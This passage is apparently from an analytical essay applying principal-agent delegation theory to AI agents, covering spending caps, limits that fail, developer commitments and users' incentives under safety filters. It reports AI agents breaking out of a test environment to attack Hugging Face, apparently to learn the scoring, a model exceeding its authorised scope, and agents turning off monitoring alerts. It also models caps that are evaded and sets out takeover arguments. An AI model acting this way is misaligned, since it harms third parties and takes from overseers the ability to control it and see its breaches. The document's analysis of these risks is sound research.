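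Ellis and Huang tested how well people can convey what they want. In their online experiment, 267 Americans made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them in similar cases. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received only a person's instructions, and another received only that person's 13 choices. Each copy then predicted what the person would choose in 13 new pairs.

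| What the AI received | Share of new choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from her choices | 73% |
| Her 13 earlier choices | 74% |

The gap between written instructions and past choices is small but statistically significant. Two well-chosen past choices were enough to match the instructions. Since AI-written instructions did about as well as the choices, people's main difficulty seems to be putting their preferences into words. People were also poor judges of which method suited them. Excluding ties, 56% chose the copy that predicted them better, which is not significantly different from guessing.

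Some of the instability may come from the principal. People whose lottery choices more often broke the rules of expected utility were harder to predict by either method, especially from their instructions.

When a principal omits instructions, b, the gap between what the AI does and what the principal wants, depends on the instructions as well as the AI. A developer that tests the system with careful instructions may therefore measure a smaller gap than a hurried customer will face. The gap can also depend on which AI receives the information. When a person's instructions and past choices pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time.

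The cap formula for an unknown bias can account for some of this, because it uses the average of b² whatever causes the gap. But a price cap would not have helped the traveller, whose problem was the layover. A limit on layovers would have helped, but if she had thought of it, she could have put it in the instruction. Broad limits, such as a ban on non-refundable purchases, are the most useful against omissions because they leave time to correct mistakes that nobody foresaw.

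### Limits that fail

Delegation theory assumes that the agent cannot choose anything outside the permitted set. In July 2026, however, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored.

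In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. One reason was that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Digital Trends reported that it could continue a task without asking permission and use outside tools even when that might be unsafe (*OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*). It had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness" (ITPro, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). The delegation models have no such trade-off, because the principal can choose the permitted set without changing how determined the agent is.

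California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that the 80 cases are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has yet ruled. We also can't calculate a failure rate without the total number of test runs.

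Arguably, well-built limits would still hold. ITPro notes that the incidents came largely from internal evaluations, not from customers' use. California itself blames a "flawed and exploitable testing environment", according to L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). But OpenAI has called the attack evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls when there aren't proper safeguards. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state also cites an OpenAI report that agents working inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, which would keep a principal from seeing breaches and knowing how often its limits fail.

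The theory can be extended to limits that sometimes fail. Suppose a cap c fails at random with probability φ, and the AI then spends what it likes. Head office's loss becomes

(1 − φ)L(c) + φb².

The second term doesn't depend on c, so the best cap is still 1 − b. Occasional failures of this kind do little harm. For the earlier AI whose bias was equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, the loss was 0.057 with a cap, 0.130 with full handover and 0.083 without the AI, so head office should use the AI as long as the cap fails less than 36% of the time.

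The answer changes if a breach lets the AI do something much worse than overspend. If head office loses 100 times as much from each breach as it would from working without the AI, the AI is worth using only if the cap fails in fewer than about one in 300 decisions. Many agents may also breach their limits at once, as happened when hundreds joined the same attack, so a company with a thousand agents can't count on most of them staying within their limits when others breach theirs.

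Failures might also depend on how tight the limit is. Suppose b = 0.3, so the usual cap is 0.7, and evading a cap takes enough effort that the AI does it only when it wants to exceed the cap by more than 0.3. Under the usual cap, the AI would evade whenever the right budget is above 0.7, and head office's loss would be 0.072 instead of the 0.054 it would be if the cap held. A cap of 1 also gives a loss of 0.072, but the AI never evades it. If evasion does any harm beyond this loss, head office should therefore choose the looser cap.

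In this example, making evasion harder is a better response to a breach than tightening the rules, which is the natural response. If the AI would evade the cap only to exceed it by more than 0.6, the usual cap of 0.7 would work again. If it would evade the cap even to exceed it by just over 0.1, the loss would be at least 0.087 under any cap, and head office would do better without the AI.

### Promises under competition

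Head office can commit to rules for an AI more easily than to rules for a human manager, because it can write the AI's permissions into software that applies them to every decision, without anyone having to resist the temptation to depart from them. But whoever wrote the permissions can usually rewrite them, and the pressure to do so may come from outside.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company manages the risks of more capable models. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, February 2026) and Transformer (*The end of voluntary pauses*, February 2026) reported.

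The argument for the change is reasonable. A developer that stops alone falls behind, and if a rival continues the same work, the pause may do little for safety. But if every developer reasons this way, none will stop. The new exception also applies when competitors are close, which is when a company is most tempted to continue and a binding promise would make the most difference.

Anthropic made its pledge to the public, whereas the principal in delegation theory makes promises to the agent. The temptation to break the promise also differs. Head office is tempted to give a manager less freedom than it promised, by overruling her when she has stayed within her limits, while a developer in a race is tempted to give its AI more freedom than it had planned.

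Some safeguards work without the developer promising them in advance. OpenAI didn't need an earlier pledge to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, because the test results were reason enough. Digital Trends reports that it also paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable systems after an agent got through a gap in its network restrictions. This fits Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen's result that a principal can expose misaligned AIs by repeated testing without committing itself in advance. However, permissions that rise with an AI's test scores do depend on the developer keeping its word.

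A third party can also hold the principal to its limits. An organisation that buys an AI can't relax the limits the vendor built in through training, though the vendor can still change them. Courts may also be able to enforce limits. California claims that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive, and wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the conduct. If the state won, breaking a public safety promise would become more expensive, but companies might respond by promising less. NPR notes that the agreement on responsible development that major AI companies have signed with the White House is not binding.

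### What users tell an AI with a filter

Limits on an AI can also affect how honestly people describe what they want. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) considers a user who describes her wishes to an AI, which then acts for her. The most she can gain by misdescribing them is the gap between what the AI does after an honest description and the best action any description could get from it. This is nearly true by definition, but it leads to what Dube calls a trilemma for safety limits. A limit rewards dishonesty if it stops an honest user from getting her best outcome but leaves that outcome available to someone who words the request differently. To keep her honest, the limit must either leave her honest result unchanged or make the better outcome unavailable however she describes her wishes.

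Dube tested this with AIs that bid for a client in an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. The rival's bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300, so a client who values the item at v does best to bid v/2. A filter then reduces the AI's bid by counting only 40% of any amount above 40.

Suppose the item is worth 200 to the client. If she says so, the AI bids 100, the filter lowers the bid to 64, and her expected gain is 29.0. If she claims it is worth 380, the AI bids 190, the filter lowers the bid to 100, and her expected gain is 33.3, the same as with no filter.

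Dube tested 25 models from five providers, and all of them left the client with a reason to exaggerate. For 17 of the models, the average gain from exaggerating was the same, 5.79, or about 15% of the most a client could expect to earn without the filter.

Testing many models makes this evidence look stronger than it is. Dube imposed the filter from outside and did not tell the models about it in the main test. Once a model bids half the reported value, the rest of the result follows by arithmetic, so the result mostly shows that current models can work out a good bid. It doesn't measure how safety training affects what users say. The study is also a single-author preprint about one artificial task, and Dube acknowledges that it illustrates the mechanism without measuring a real safety system.

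Dube's comparison of different kinds of limit is more useful. With a hard cap of 40 on the bid, the client gained nothing by exaggerating, whichever model she used, but the cap cost her 16.2 on average. When Dube let five models choose from a short list of allowed bids that included v/2, four chose it after an honest report. The fifth, GPT-4o, usually bid too high. Dube also told the same five models the filter's formula. This worked for only two of them, and the other three overcorrected and did worse than before.

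In delegation theory, the agent picks the best option from a permitted set, as it does with the list or the hard cap. Such a set therefore gives the user no new reason to misdescribe what she wants. A filter that alters the AI's choice afterwards can give her a reason, just as managers learn to pad their requests when head office trims every one.

Users have a reason to adjust their instructions to a biased AI even without a filter. If the AI always spends 0.1 more than the user asks for, and she knows this, she can ask for 0.1 less. This adjustment could remove a known bias without any cap if the AI takes its target from the instructions, but head office can't use it with a manager whose preferences are fixed.

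### Whether the older theory transfers

Economists and AI researchers were arguing about how far principal-agent theory applies to AI before most of these models existed. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a future in which AI systems gradually gain influence at humans' expense. The economist Robin Hanson responded that the literature on agency gives little reason to expect smarter agents to take vastly more from their principals. Christiano replied that his scenario didn't need unusually large gains from each task. Ordinary gains could add up until AI systems had more influence over the future than people did, and the theory of a single delegated task doesn't cover what an agent does with its gains later.

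Sceptics also pointed to features of the older models that fit advanced AI badly. In those models, the principal is rarely less capable than the agent and usually knows every action the agent could take, whereas many fears about AI concern harmful actions that nobody anticipated. Results often depend on details of the set-up, so a finding about managers may not apply to AI. Delegation theory assumes that the principal can restrict the agent's options, so it can't show whether anyone could confine an advanced AI.

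Hanson answered that human agents also do things their principals never thought of. He argued that critics must either claim that AI is very different in this respect or accept that modelling such oversights would add to the existing theory, in which case it was mainly up to them to build the models. Some economists doubted that such a model would teach much, since its conclusion would follow almost directly from the assumption that the principal had overlooked something. Hanson replied that supply and demand is also simple but still useful.

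The models of 2025 and 2026 answer part of this criticism. Dworczak and Smolin's decision maker doesn't need to know what a misaligned AI wants. In the model by Herrmann and colleagues, the AI can do things the principal can't, and Bergemann and colleagues let it hide its abilities. But their AI still chooses from a known set of actions, and the principal has to assign a probability to each kind of AI it might face. The models leave out actions the principal has never imagined. A spending cap rules out every larger purchase, including ones nobody thought of, but it has no effect on actions that cost nothing.

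The older theory had good reason to rule out transfers, but that assumption is also weaker for AI. Bergemann and colleagues point out that rewards in training have no upper limit and need not cost money. A developer could in principle remove a known bias by building the earlier charge of 2b per unit into the training rewards. Bergemann and colleagues also show that, when the biases of several AIs are unknown but follow a known pattern, linking the AIs' rewards can bring their choices close to the principal's ideal. In another example, a weaker AI that can see a stronger one's bias, but not the state, chooses the stronger AI's rewards from a menu. With the right menu, the stronger AI takes the principal's favourite action in every state, even if the weaker AI is biased.

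These results assume that the AI treats the rewards as its own payoff. The rewards may also depend on the state, so the developer has to find out what the right action was, at least in training. A company that only buys access to an AI usually can't set its rewards but can decide which actions to allow, so delegation theory fits the AI's customers better than its developers.

Hardly any of this work estimates how likely an AI is to break its limits. In the calculation above, where a breach was very costly, whether head office should use the AI at all depended on that probability. Estimating it would require records of how often AI systems kept to their limits as well as how often they broke them.
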